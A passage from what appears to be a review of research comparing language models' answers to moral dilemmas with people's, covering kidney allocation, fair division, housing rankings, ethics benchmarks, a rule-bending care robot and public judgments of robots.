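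Choi and colleagues also asked models to invent alternatives. In paired comparisons, evaluators preferred GPT-5's compromises to those from other sources 58% of the time, against 29% for compromises written by people. For reframings, the rates were 68% and 24%. But evaluators found GPT-5's reframings only about as feasible as people's, and less feasible than those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers judged the proposals only as text, and they had told the models to look for alternatives. A model that can invent a good compromise when asked may still choose between two bad options if a user presents only those.

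### What is right, what people do and what the model would do

A model's answer also depends on whose decision the question is about. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) uses scenarios in which somebody witnesses a crime. The researchers varied the crime's seriousness and whether the offender was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. They asked whether it was right to report the crime, whether people report it, or "Do you report it?" They put 1,296 prompts to each of six models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini, o3-mini, Qwen3 30B and DeepSeek-V3.1.

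On average, the models answered that reporting was right in more than 90% of cases and that they would report about as often, but they predicted that people would report only about half the time. When a best friend committed a burglary, for example, o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that people would not do it, because loyalty might override the impulse. The predictions also depended much more than the other answers on how close the witness was to the offender.

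The researchers reasonably worry that advice from such models may seem detached from how people behave. But a difference between what a model recommends and what it predicts isn't necessarily a fault, since a person can also believe that witnesses should report a friend and expect most of them to stay silent. The study also doesn't establish that the predictions are accurate. The researchers compared them with four annotators' judgments of 80 cases, but the annotators judged whether someone should report the crime, not whether people do.

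"Do you report it?" is the hardest of the three questions to interpret, since a chatbot doesn't normally witness burglaries. The model may be describing what it would do if it had access to a telephone, playing the part of a witness, or saying what it considers right. Its answer is also only a stated choice, and in the experiments on people, stated choices did not reliably predict real ones.

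## Comparing language models with people on scarce medical resources

A model's answers to a dilemma are easier to interpret alongside people's answers. Several research teams have therefore asked models questions that people had already answered in surveys about kidneys and other scarce resources.

### Rerunning a survey on a model

The model receives the same introduction as the human participants, then the same pairs of patients in the same order. Its earlier answers stay in the conversation, because a person taking the survey would remember them. The researcher then starts a new conversation and repeats the survey, treating each run as one participant.

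There are several ways to compare the results, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose 80% of people give a kidney to patient A and 20% give it to patient B. The table shows three invented models.

| Model | Agrees with the majority? | Chance of matching a randomly chosen person | Difference from people's share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses A | Yes | 80% | 20 points |
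| Chooses A in 80% of runs | Yes | 68% | 0 points |
| Chooses A in 30% of runs | No | 38% | 50 points |

If 80% of people choose A and 20% choose B, a model that chooses A in 80% of runs reproduces their disagreement exactly. But it matches a randomly chosen person only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a model that always chooses A matches 80% of the time. A researcher who only counts matches with individuals will therefore favour models whose answers don't reflect the disagreement, so it is important to compare the whole distribution of answers too.

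### Who gets the kidney?

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) reran three surveys on models that included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. One survey had 14 pairs of patients who differed in age, alcohol consumption before diagnosis or number of dependent children. Nine pairs differed in only one of these attributes. According to the survey's introduction, the patient who did not get the kidney would probably die within a year. Each model completed the survey 60 times.

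The models mostly agreed with the majority of people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers, but not in how they weighed dependents. When two patients differed only in their number of children, most people chose the one with more. The table shows how often six of the models chose the patient with more children in two of the pairs.

| Model | Two children rather than one (both aged 32) | Aged 32 with two children rather than 18 with none |
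|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52% | 83% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8% | 20% |

The models disagreed with one another as well as with people. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave the same answer when both patients were 32 but opposite answers when the patient without children was younger.

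People chose against the majority 17.3% of the time, while the models did so between 0.2% and 6.2% of the time, depending on the model. The detailed figures indicate that Dickerson and colleagues compared each model with its own majority, not with people's. A low percentage therefore shows that a model's answers were consistent, but they may still differ from most people's. The comparison is also between disagreement among many people and variation within a single model. The researchers defend this by arguing that anyone who used a model for such decisions would put many cases to the same one, so users would get that model's range of answers.

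They also report that most models reversed two of their choices when the researchers changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. These reversals may be a mistake in the tables. At the normal temperature, GPT-4o always chose the lighter drinker in one pair and the patient with more children in another. At both a lower and a higher temperature, it always made the opposite choices. Swapping the two rows would remove the reversals for GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3.

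### Trade-offs between attributes

A model can match people's preferences on each attribute separately but still weigh the attributes differently. In another of the surveys, 289 people compared eight kinds of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. Every model's best two and worst two candidates matched people's, but many models gave drinking more weight than age, while people gave age more weight.

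Some models' rankings depended almost entirely on one attribute. DeepSeek-R1 ranked a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer above a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank. Llama 3.3 ranked a 70-year-old with cancer who rarely drank above a healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily. People generally put age first, but they made exceptions when the younger patient both drank heavily and had cancer.

These priorities sometimes depended on whether the conversation included a model's earlier answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked drinking habits above age when it did, but always chose the younger patient when each pair appeared in a separate conversation.

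The third survey included pairs in which one patient was better on every attribute and pairs that had divided people. On the easy pairs, more than 90% of people typically agreed, and the models agreed with them. On the divisive pairs, most models often chose the patient most people had rejected. For example, models put more weight on the years of life a patient would gain and the hours they could work after the transplant, while people put more weight on time on the waiting list. A model that agrees with people on easy cases may therefore give little guidance about what they would want in hard ones.

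### Coin flips and fine-tuning

Dickerson and colleagues also repeated the 14 pairs with a third option, "Flip a coin". People chose it throughout the survey, but most models hardly ever did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, though much less often than people did.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, made models more willing to flip a coin. The researchers took data from 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs, trained four open models on everyone's first 30 answers, and tested them on the last 10. The table shows the percentage of answers each model predicted correctly.

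| Model | Two options, before and after | With a coin flip, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0 → 76.7 | 45.2 → 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9 → 73.6 | 45.9 → 59.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1 → 72.1 | 41.4 → 56.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3 → 69.3 | 40.9 → 57.4 |

These are large improvements, but a decision tree, a much simpler program that learns a series of yes-or-no rules, reached 77.6% and 64.4% with the same data.

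More than 60% of the fine-tuned models' coin flips were for pairs in which the person had chosen a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped a coin. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned when indecision is appropriate. That may be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it, because the models had no information about whose answer they were predicting. If every person flipped a coin for a random 20% of pairs, a model that also flipped a coin 20% of the time would have the right overall rate, but 80% of its coin flips would still be for pairs in which the person had chosen a patient.

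In a separate test, the researchers showed larger models 20 of one person's decisions and asked them to predict the next 20. With only two options, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 60.5% without the examples to 57.2% with them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 58.5% to 64.2%. A small neural network trained on the same 20 decisions reached 82.4%. Each person's decisions were therefore fairly predictable, but the language models made little use of the examples.

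### Judging responsibility without acting on it

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) studied patients whose own behaviour may have caused their illness. They tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They ran seven of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations. The human answers came from an earlier study by Chan and colleagues.

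In these vignettes, patients A and B both need a kidney and are alike except that B has smoked, drunk heavily, used drugs or, in some versions, eaten badly. In one set, the kidney has already gone to A rather than B because of B's behaviour. Respondents rated B's responsibility on a scale from 1 to 5.

| B's responsibility for | People | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
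| The behaviour | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.45 |
| The kidney failure | 3.94 | 3.91 | 3.66 |
| Not receiving the kidney | 3.56 | 3.55 | 3.23 |

The reasoning models' averages were almost identical to people's. People and models also held B less responsible for not getting the kidney if B had given up the behaviour after the diagnosis.

In the other set, respondents decided who should get the kidney. B had stopped the behaviour and was unlikely to start again, and B's doctor expected both patients to recover equally well and live equally long. The kidney could go to A, to B or to a patient chosen at random. People gave it to A 67.6% of the time and to B 3.2%, which leaves about 29% for the random option. Reasoning models gave it to A only 9.4% of the time and non-reasoning models 24.7%. Overall, the models chose the random option in 82.6% of their answers.

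One exception was Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose A and never randomised. Another, GPT-5.4-mini, came closest to the human pattern but gave the kidney to B about 20% of the time, which hardly any people did.

On a 7-point scale, models gave an average rating of 5.6 to the statement that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of B's behaviour. People gave it 3.9, which is close to neutral. Two-thirds of people favoured A, but as a group they did not clearly consider it fair to decide this way. Models also agreed much less than people that B would be at fault for missing out (2.9 against 4.8).

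Hosseini and colleagues call this pattern a judgment-consequence gap, because the models' judgment that B is responsible doesn't affect their choice of who gets the kidney. The models' answers are consistent with one another, although the name could suggest hypocrisy. Somebody can believe both that smokers are responsible for smoking and that hospitals shouldn't punish them for it.

The models' explanations fit this reading. Hosseini and colleagues examined 279 answers in which a model rated B highly responsible but still randomised. In 97% of them, the model acknowledged B's responsibility and then appealed to fairness or equal treatment. The researchers warn that their keyword-based classification was coarse. A model that chooses to randomise will also almost inevitably mention fairness, and its explanation doesn't prove what produced the choice.

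Whether B could have known about the risk affected models' ratings of B's responsibility far more than people's. When B had no easy access to information about the risk, models' average rating of B's responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.1 to 2.1 on the 7-point scale, while people's averages across the same conditions differed by only 0.4. Models' ratings were about as low when a person or an AI system had wrongly assured B that the behaviour was safe, with little difference between the two sources.

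### Why the two kidney studies differ

Models rarely chose to flip a coin in Dickerson and colleagues' study but usually randomised in Hosseini and colleagues' study. Both teams tested whether the wording of the third option explained these results. Dickerson and colleagues replaced the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", but most models still rarely chose the third option.

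Hosseini and colleagues tried four labels for the same option on five of the models they tested. The models selected "decide randomly" 79.3% of the time, "leave it to chance" 77.8%, "flip a coin" 73.5% and "decline to choose" 59.1%. The wording "flip a coin" therefore can't explain why models avoided that option in the earlier study.

Hosseini and colleagues think the difference comes from how the patients were described. In the earlier study, the patients often differed in age or dependents, which many people accept as reasons to prefer one of them. In the later study, they differed only in past behaviour, which the models declined to use as a reason.

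This can't be the whole explanation, because three of the 14 pairs in the earlier study also differed only in drinking. The doctor's assurance may explain the different results. Without it, a model could take heavy drinking as a sign that the transplant would do less good, which would be a medical reason to choose the other patient. One result from a hip replacement version of the later study is consistent with this. In that version, smoking had not caused the illness but made infection after surgery more likely. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning gave the operation to the non-smoker in 85% of its answers, although it had always randomised in the kidney version. But most other models changed much less, and the overall difference between the medical settings was not statistically significant.

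Earlier answers in the conversation may also have affected the models' choices. When Dickerson and colleagues removed those answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped a coin for two pairs of patients that differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 always did so for one. When Hosseini and colleagues asked each question in a separate conversation, random choices fell from 83% to 64%. A model may keep using the approach it started with, whether that was choosing a patient or randomising.

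The two studies also used different generations of models, and only Llama 3.3 70B was in both. A direct test would present pairs that differ only in drinking to the same models, with and without the doctor's assurance, and ask about each pair in a separate conversation.

### Expensive treatments for rare diseases

In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 208 vignettes about rare diseases. Each vignette offered two medically defensible options that favoured different values, such as respecting the patient's wishes or sharing resources fairly (justice). When one option represented justice, models chose it 57% to 70% of the time, more often than they chose options representing any other value.

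Zhao and colleagues conclude that models put equal distribution above patients' needs. But they define equality in terms of whether a very expensive treatment is justified when it uses a disproportionate share of a health budget. A model might reject a treatment costing $2 million a year because the money could save more lives elsewhere, even if the model gives no weight to equal shares.

The researchers also found that models favoured different values depending on who was making the decision, a pattern they call an authority bias. The odds of choosing the option that respected the patient's wishes were 5.7 times higher when an individual decided than when a committee did. But the researchers didn't change only the decision-maker in the same case, so committee cases may have differed in other ways. For example, committees often decide how to share a budget, while individuals often decide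 about their own care. The study also has no human answers to the same vignettes, so it can't show whether people would respond differently.

### Judging one's own share

Respondents in the medical studies decide what other people receive. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, instead asked models to judge their own share, using questions that 150 people had already answered. In one example, the respondent is one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure that the respondent values at $236 in total. The respondent gets a trophy and a jacket, together worth $73.

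The share is proportional, because it is worth more than $59, a quarter of the total. The division may still not be envy-free, because the respondent may prefer someone else's share. For instance, if another pirate gets a stone bust, a diamond and a radio, the respondent would value that share at $101. Removing the $38 diamond would lower its value to $63 and end the envy, so the division meets a weaker standard called envy-freeness up to one good.

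People accepted shares that met only the weaker standards about half the time. Most models accepted them much less often, and the most advanced reasoning models almost never did. Models accepted envy-free shares more readily than people. Across all the questions, the seven main models matched 55% to 67% of individual answers. Phi-4-14B, a small and less advanced model, had the best match.

In one version, respondents could swap shares after learning how the other pirates valued the shares. All the models accepted more than 80% of the available swaps that benefited both sides, while people accepted fewer than half. But a substantial number of people made swaps that helped another pirate at their own expense, which most models never did.

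How closely a model resembled people depended on which question the researchers used. When Han and colleagues asked directly, people judged 73% of shares acceptable, but they kept only 31% when they could swap. DeepSeek-R1 moved in the opposite direction, judging 25% acceptable and keeping 46%. The researchers count keeping a share as judging it fair, although a person can swap a share they consider fair for a better one.

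### Ranking people for housing

Caseworkers and triage nurses often have to rank hundreds of people rather than choose between two. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) asked three small models to compare people in pairs, then combined the answers into a ranking. They used records of homeless households in St. Louis and of hospital emergency patients.

Like the models that compared moral violations, these models sometimes chose in circles, putting Ann before Ben, Ben before Cara and Cara before Ann. Pokharel and colleagues measured how often such circles occurred:

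ζ = 1 − T ÷ Tmax

T is the number of circular trios and Tmax is the largest number possible. A ζ of 1 means there are no circular trios. With 30 people there are 4,060 trios, of which at most 1,120 can be circular. If the model chose at random in every pair, about a quarter of the trios (1,015) would be circular, and ζ would be about 0.09.

The researchers also compared the rankings from two separate runs. This is a different test, because a model could avoid circles within each run and still produce a different ranking every time. Llama had the fewest circles in all four sets of records, but Qwen's rankings were the most similar across runs. Qwen also had the most circles in three of the four sets, so a user who checked only one kind of consistency could pick the wrong model.

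Neither test shows whether a ranking is fair, since a consistently prejudiced model would pass both. *Street-Level AI* (2025) compared models' rankings of homeless households with official vulnerability scores and found large differences. Those scores are not a reliable standard of fairness either. Pokharel and colleagues cite evidence that such scoring tools can be racially biased and often predict outcomes poorly.

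### When a mismatch is an error

Whether a difference between a model's answers and people's answers is an error depends on what the model is for. Every difference is an error if a researcher wants the model to predict survey answers, but for a hospital that wants advice, people's answers are only one kind of evidence about what it should do.

In the study of responsibility, people and models favoured different principles, both of which have serious defenders. One is that people who knowingly damage their health should have a weaker claim to a scarce organ. The other is that patients with the same need and prospects should have the same chance. Hosseini and colleagues say they are describing the difference, not endorsing either side, because there is no consensus that behaviour should count. The people surveyed were also divided, and almost a third did not choose A.

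Some mismatches between models and people are grounds for criticism. If a model changes its preference between two patients because it can no longer see its earlier answers, the preference is hard to defend as a different moral view. Randomising between patients who differ only in past behaviour is easier to defend as one, though not justified by stability alone, because it remained the most common choice when the researchers reworded the option, asked each question separately or changed the illness.

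Dickerson and colleagues worry that a model which nearly always gives the same answer hides reasonable disagreement. This is a problem for an adviser, because a doctor who sees a single confident recommendation may not realise how many people would reject it. But a hospital shouldn't make its decisions as varied as people's answers. If 20% of people would choose B, picking B at random in 20% of identical cases would be a hidden lottery. It would be better for the model to give a recommendation, report how many people disagreed and explain their reasons. Dickerson and colleagues similarly recommend showing several plausible options and how often people or models choose each one.

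A model that follows a strict principle can also leave someone else worse off. Han and colleagues point out that when no perfectly fair division is possible, a model negotiating for someone might reject a share that the person would have accepted. This mismatch matters even if the model's standard is philosophically defensible, because the model is supposed to represent that person.

An arXiv search found no study comparing language models with people on vaccine priority, although *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of models' behaviour, includes questions about which of two groups should receive a hospital's only five doses. Rerunning the vaccination experiment on models would require giving them and the human participants the same figure for how many people the celebrities will persuade. Otherwise, a difference in forecasts could be mistaken for a difference in values.

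## Using dilemmas to test whether a machine acts ethically

The models in the kidney and housing studies were mostly general-purpose systems. Machine ethics researchers also build agents specifically to make ethical decisions. For years, they usually tested how well an agent made these decisions by giving it a dilemma.

### Dilemmas as benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing systems. Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018), in *Cake, death, and trolleys*, proposed using ethical dilemmas as benchmarks, but not classic ones such as the trolley problem. They thought the classic dilemmas less useful because nobody expects a machine to settle a dispute between moral theories; its developers will choose a theory for it or train it to recognise ethical options.

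They preferred "common sense" dilemmas, which are easy for people but not for machines. In one, a robot must choose between baking its user a cake and killing the user. A machine has no reason to prefer the cake until somebody programs or trains it to. They also recommended dilemmas that arise only for machines. For example, a lorry that takes control from its driver when people are ahead could prevent a terrorist attack, but hijackers could stop any such lorry by standing in front of it.

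The researchers, most of them master's students in Bergen, built a searchable online collection of dilemmas. Each entry had fields for the possible actions and the duties at stake, but no separate field for the correct answer. The answer to the cake dilemma is clear enough without one, but two testers could watch a machine make the same decision in the lorry dilemma and disagree about whether it had passed.

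Two years later, Nallur listed four dilemmas in common use: the trolley, the cake, a robot that could sacrifice itself to save an object from a burning room, and a healthcare robot that could lie to get a patient to exercise. Nallur accepted that the list might reflect technologists' biases, but argued that engineers need an objective test and would keep using dilemmas until somebody proposed an alternative. Developers had done little testing. Of the ten systems in Nallur's comparison, they had tried three with users and had tested four with neither users nor simulations.

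Researchers now have more ways to test whether a machine acts ethically, mostly for language models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) surveys several kinds of benchmark, including questions with labelled answers, computer-generated dilemmas, fables and tests of utilitarian reasoning. Some grade a model's reasoning instead of its verdict.

### LaCroix's objection

LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that using dilemmas as benchmarks misunderstands what they are for. The argument has five steps:

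1. A benchmark consists of a dataset and a metric. In image recognition, the dataset might be labelled photographs and the metric the percentage that a program labels correctly.
2. A benchmark made of dilemmas therefore needs a correct answer to each one. Researchers who use the Moral Machine for this purpose take the answers from its visitors' choices.
3. Those choices show what people prefer. The researchers are using survey data as a substitute for moral facts.
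4. The dilemmas can't supply the missing facts, because philosophers design them to have no clear solution. A philosopher changes a story until people's intuitions change, then looks for an explanation. The conclusion is conditional: if you have these intuitions, this principle may explain them.
5. A high score therefore shows that a machine agrees with a group of people, not that it acts ethically.

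LaCroix worries that a company could call its car "ethical" because it did well on such a test. LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, extend the objection to all benchmarks for ethics. They would prefer that researchers talk about "values", because this naturally raises the question of whose values a test measures. They also cite a finding about ordinary benchmarks, that on average 3.3% of the labels in some widely used datasets were wrong. Researchers can check whether a photograph shows an apple by looking at it again, but they have no similar way to check an answer to the footbridge case.

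The fourth step needs qualifying, because a question without an agreed answer may still have a correct one. LaCroix concedes in a footnote that dilemmas could serve as tests if somebody established the right method for resolving them, such as a utilitarian calculation. Nobody has, so the objection holds against using the trolley problem as a benchmark, though not against using the cake dilemma, which has an obvious answer. LaCroix lists Bjørgen and colleagues among researchers who use dilemmas as benchmarks, but they had already set aside most of the classic cases.

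The objection also does not rule out using surveys to measure what the public will accept. LaCroix agrees that this is a reasonable target for somebody who thinks there are no objective moral facts. It is a mistake, however, to report public acceptance as if it showed what is ethical.

### Checking an agent against its own theory

Some tests don't require a correct answer. For example, a tester can swap the options and see whether a model's choice changes. However, the small model trained on dilemmas from novels improved on that test without judging any better.

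A tester can also check whether an agent follows the moral theory its designers gave it. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe doing this with a model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a system. Their robot could intercept a person who was walking towards danger. It chose between actions by applying the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. The model checker tried every way the laws could rank two or three actions and verified that the robot endangered itself only when every alternative broke a higher law.

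This is much stronger evidence than a few successful trials, but it only concerns whether the robot follows Asimov's laws. Dennis and Fisher used the laws only as a test case and called the laws' shortcomings obvious.

Dennis and Fisher argue that this gap can't be filled just by asking the people affected to approve the theory and its settings. Their example is a smart home they had programmed themselves. The home followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad outcome as the means to a good one. They gave people's safety a utility of +10 and having the lights on a utility of −1, because lights use electricity.

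When a fire broke out at night, the home would not evacuate people, even though evacuating had a total utility of +9. People needed the lights on to see their way out, so the lights were a means of getting them to safety. The lights also had a negative utility, and the principle forbids using anything with negative utility as a means.

In the simplified version that Dennis and Fisher print, the plan also seems to break a second condition. They list the lights being on as something the home intends, and the principle forbids intending anything with a negative utility.

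Each setting looks harmless, so a resident could easily have approved them all. The developers also missed the problem and at first couldn't agree on a solution. They now lean towards attaching the −1 to the electricity used, which is a side effect of the lights being on and not a means of escape. The total would still be +9, but the home would evacuate. So a designer can get every stakeholder utility right and still cause a disaster by attaching one to the wrong event.

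Dennis and Fisher therefore also test specific scenarios, such as whether the home always evacuates during a fire, day or night. LaCroix's objection doesn't apply to this test, because nobody disputes what the right answer is.

### Scoring the reasoning instead of the verdict

People who disagree about whether to pull the lever may still agree on what a careful answer should mention. MoReBench, which Chiu and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a benchmark based on this idea. Philosophers wrote a scoring rubric of 10 to 30 weighted criteria for each of its 1,000 scenarios, and a language model judges whether an answer meets each criterion. In the vaccination dilemma, an answer might gain marks for mentioning the people who would have to wait and for asking how many people the celebrities would persuade, and it might lose marks for advising the volunteer to lie about the arrangement.

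Strong models scored only about 60% to 75%. Zhu and Lazar argue that these scores underrate them. When they asked three leading models to write their own rubrics, the results covered 84% to 89% of the content of the philosophers' rubrics. But four much smaller models covered 81% to 86%, so this exercise doesn't separate strong models from weak ones. It also tests only whether models can list considerations, which is easier than weighing them.

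Zhu and Lazar then examined the rubrics. MoReBench's own instructions require each criterion to describe something that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro classified 44% of the 11,450 criteria as too specific and rewrote them. The table shows how the same answers scored before and after the rewrite.

| Model | Original rubrics | Rewritten rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
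| GPT-5.4 | 70.2 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B (a small model) | 69.7 | 89.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.4 | 84.2 |
| Average of 13 models | 70.9 | 89.3 |

The rewording raised the average score by 18.4 points, more than the 11.7 points that had separated the best model from the worst. Scores on the original rubrics depended heavily on how the philosophers had phrased their points.

The new scores may not be more accurate. A vaguer criterion is easier to meet, and the two models that did the rewriting were also tested. After the rewrite, a small model came within about a point of Claude Opus 4.6. Zhu and Lazar take this as a sign that even small models can organise moral considerations well, but the test may have become too easy.

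Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that they had no human-written answers for comparison, so nobody knows what score a thoughtful person would get. They also note that the rubrics can't show whether a model's recommendation follows from its reasoning.

Scoring the reasoning only partly answers LaCroix's objection. The criteria are less controversial than a verdict on the footbridge case, but someone still has to choose them and decide how much each one counts.

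### A care robot that can bend rules

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a simulated robot that can depart from its rules. The robot reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. The resident postpones the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that the resident hasn't taken the medicine.

The robot can alert a care worker, remind the resident again, or record the missed dose and reset its timer. A care worker reads the records a few times a week. Alerting a care worker immediately is better for the resident's health but may override a deliberate choice to skip the dose.

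The robot evaluates each option in four steps:

1. It checks the option against two rules. It must obey the resident, and it must report a resident who acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine.
2. It calculates stakeholder utilities for the resident's autonomy and wellbeing.
3. It finds the three most similar cases in a database. For each case, a care practitioner with more than ten years' experience had judged whether the action was acceptable and which value it served.
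4. If the practitioner's judgments conflict with the rules, the robot consults its "character". This consists of settings for how much it values autonomy, how much it values wellbeing and how much risk it will take. It bends the rule only if doing so fits these settings.

On autonomy, obeying the resident scores 1, recording the missed dose scores 0.5, and alerting a care worker scores −0.7. Each further reminder scores 0.1 lower than the one before. The wellbeing score depends on how important the medicine is and how many doses the resident has missed.

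Suppose the practitioner favoured recording the dose to respect the resident's autonomy, although the rules require a report. If the robot's autonomy setting is C, on a scale up to 10, recording must score at least (10 − C) ÷ 10 on autonomy. Recording passes at a setting of 8, where the threshold is 0.2, but fails at a setting of 3, where the threshold is 0.7. It must also not reduce wellbeing too much or carry too much risk.

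The score of 0.5 assumes that the resident meant to skip the dose. If the resident forgot, recording the missed dose does little for their autonomy. An error in this score would affect more than the second step, because the robot also uses the utilities to decide which past cases are similar.

Ramanayake and Nallur tested four characters in six versions of the dilemma. In every version, the resident kept postponing and acknowledging reminders without taking the medicine. The table shows what the robots eventually did in three of the versions.

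| Robot's character | Painkiller, no earlier missed doses | Painkiller, two missed doses | Insulin, no earlier missed doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values autonomy, avoids risk | Keeps reminding | Keeps reminding | Alerts care worker |
| Values autonomy, accepts risk | Records | Records | Alerts care worker |
| Moderate on all three settings | Records | Keeps reminding | Alerts care worker |
| Values wellbeing, accepts risk | Alerts care worker | Alerts care worker | Alerts care worker |
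| Practitioner's advice | Record | Record | Alert care worker |

The characters mattered only when the stakes were fairly low. With insulin, the practitioner agreed with the reporting rule, so no robot departed from it. The cautious robot that valued autonomy shows a weakness of the design. It rated recording as too risky and alerting as too intrusive, so it kept reminding a resident who repeatedly ignored it.

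Two ethicists rated each robot in each version from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable). The average was 4.1, and only one of the 48 ratings was below 3. But Ramanayake and Nallur had asked the ethicists to consider the robot's character, its rules and the practitioner's opinion, so the ratings partly measure whether the robot behaved as its designers intended.

This is clearest in the version with a moderately important medicine and two missed doses. All four robots did the same thing, alerting the care worker at the first opportunity, but one ethicist gave the two robots that valued autonomy most a 3, the moderate robot a 4 and the robot that valued wellbeing a 5. The ethicist explained that the first two should have done more to protect autonomy, as their characters required, even against the practitioner's advice.

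The test shows that the settings change the robot's behaviour in understandable ways. It is weaker evidence that the behaviour is right, because one practitioner supplied the database, two ethicists judged the results and no real resident took part. Ramanayake and Nallur describe the system as a simplified illustration that is not ready for real use.

### Do people judge machines and humans alike?

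A care home that adopted such a robot would have to choose its character, and could ask how people think a human carer should act, how they think a robot should act, or how they think engineers should program one. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) tested whether these questions get the same answers. They asked 1,002 American adults about a runaway mine train with four miners on board. All four will die unless someone diverts the train, but diverting it will kill one miner on a side track. Each participant read one of four versions.

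| Who is judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| A repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| A repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| A repair robot that company engineers programmed | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

People judged the repairman and the robot about equally. Mentioning the engineers lowered support for diverting the train. Compared with the version that left the engineers out, the share who thought the train should be diverted was 10.4 percentage points lower when participants judged the programmed robot and 13.4 points lower when they judged the engineers, both statistically significant differences.

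The comparison with the repairman provides weaker evidence. Support for diverting the train was 7.8 points lower for the engineers than for the repairman, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.058). Chen and Xie describe the judgments about programming as markedly more deontological, but more than 60% of every group still favoured the sacrifice.

One possible explanation is that programming turns a tragic exception into a standing policy. Another is that some people may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. Participants' comments offer some support for the second explanation. Objections to robots making moral decisions were a main or secondary theme in 12.4% of comments about the programmed robot, compared with 5.6% of those about the engineers. The word "company" may also have made some participants suspicious of the engineers' motives.

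*Innocence over utilitarianism* (Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues, 2023) describes a rescue dilemma in which two drunk people's motorboat hits a fisherman's boat. All three fall into the water, and a lifeguard has time to save either the fisherman or the pair. Unlike in the trolley problem, the lifeguard acts either way, so a dislike of intervening can't explain the answers.

In the first experiment by Sundvall and colleagues, 216 Finnish speakers rated their approval of a lifeguard's decision on a 7-point scale. They rated a robot's decision 1.01 points higher when it saved the innocent fisherman than when it saved the two people who had caused the accident. For a human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31 points and not significant. When all the victims were equally innocent or equally to blame, people instead favoured saving the greater number. The researchers conclude that people hold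 robots more strictly than humans to whichever norm stands out in the story.

The difference between robots and humans was barely statistically significant in each of the first three experiments (p-values of about 0.04), and it disappeared in a version with one drunk boater instead of two. The researchers found similar patterns in later, larger studies, which makes it less likely that the original results were a coincidence.

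The results of the mine and boat studies may differ because participants answered different questions. Chen and Xie asked what the agent should do, while Sundvall and colleagues asked people to evaluate a decision the agent had already made. People could agree on what a lifeguard should do but forgive a human more readily than a machine for doing something else.

The type of dilemma also matters. Chen and Xie cite a 2025 study by Kneer and Viehoff in which people were more likely to want an AI system than a human to put fairness above total welfare when sharing scarce resources. A survey about human doctors therefore may not show a hospital what patients want from an allocation program.

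### When programming an act differs from doing it

The public may have good reason to judge programmers differently. In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) reject the idea that we may program a machine to do something only if a person could permissibly do it in the same situation. They argue that programming gives a machine a disposition to act in a certain way, and that giving it that disposition can be justified even when the act would be wrong for a person.

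One reason is deterrence. Suppose everyone knows that police robots will respond to any kidnapping by killing both the kidnappers and the hostages. There might then be no kidnappings. Programming the robots this way could be permissible, although it would be wrong for a human operator to order such an attack during a real kidnapping. The example depends on the threat always working, which a real police force could not guarantee.

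Their other argument concerns what programmers don't know. Ali, Bianca and Annabelle are unconscious and have the same disease. It will soon develop into one of three equally likely forms, each harmless to one of them and fatal to the other two. A drug saves the two who would have died but kills the one who would have lived.

Once doctors know which form the disease has taken, giving the drug means killing an identifiable healthy patient to save two others. Most people would refuse. But suppose someone must program a medical robot before the disease develops. At that point, programming it to give the drug lowers each patient's chance of dying from two-thirds to one-third. Francis and Karhu conclude that this is permissible, even though it would be wrong for a person to give the drug later.

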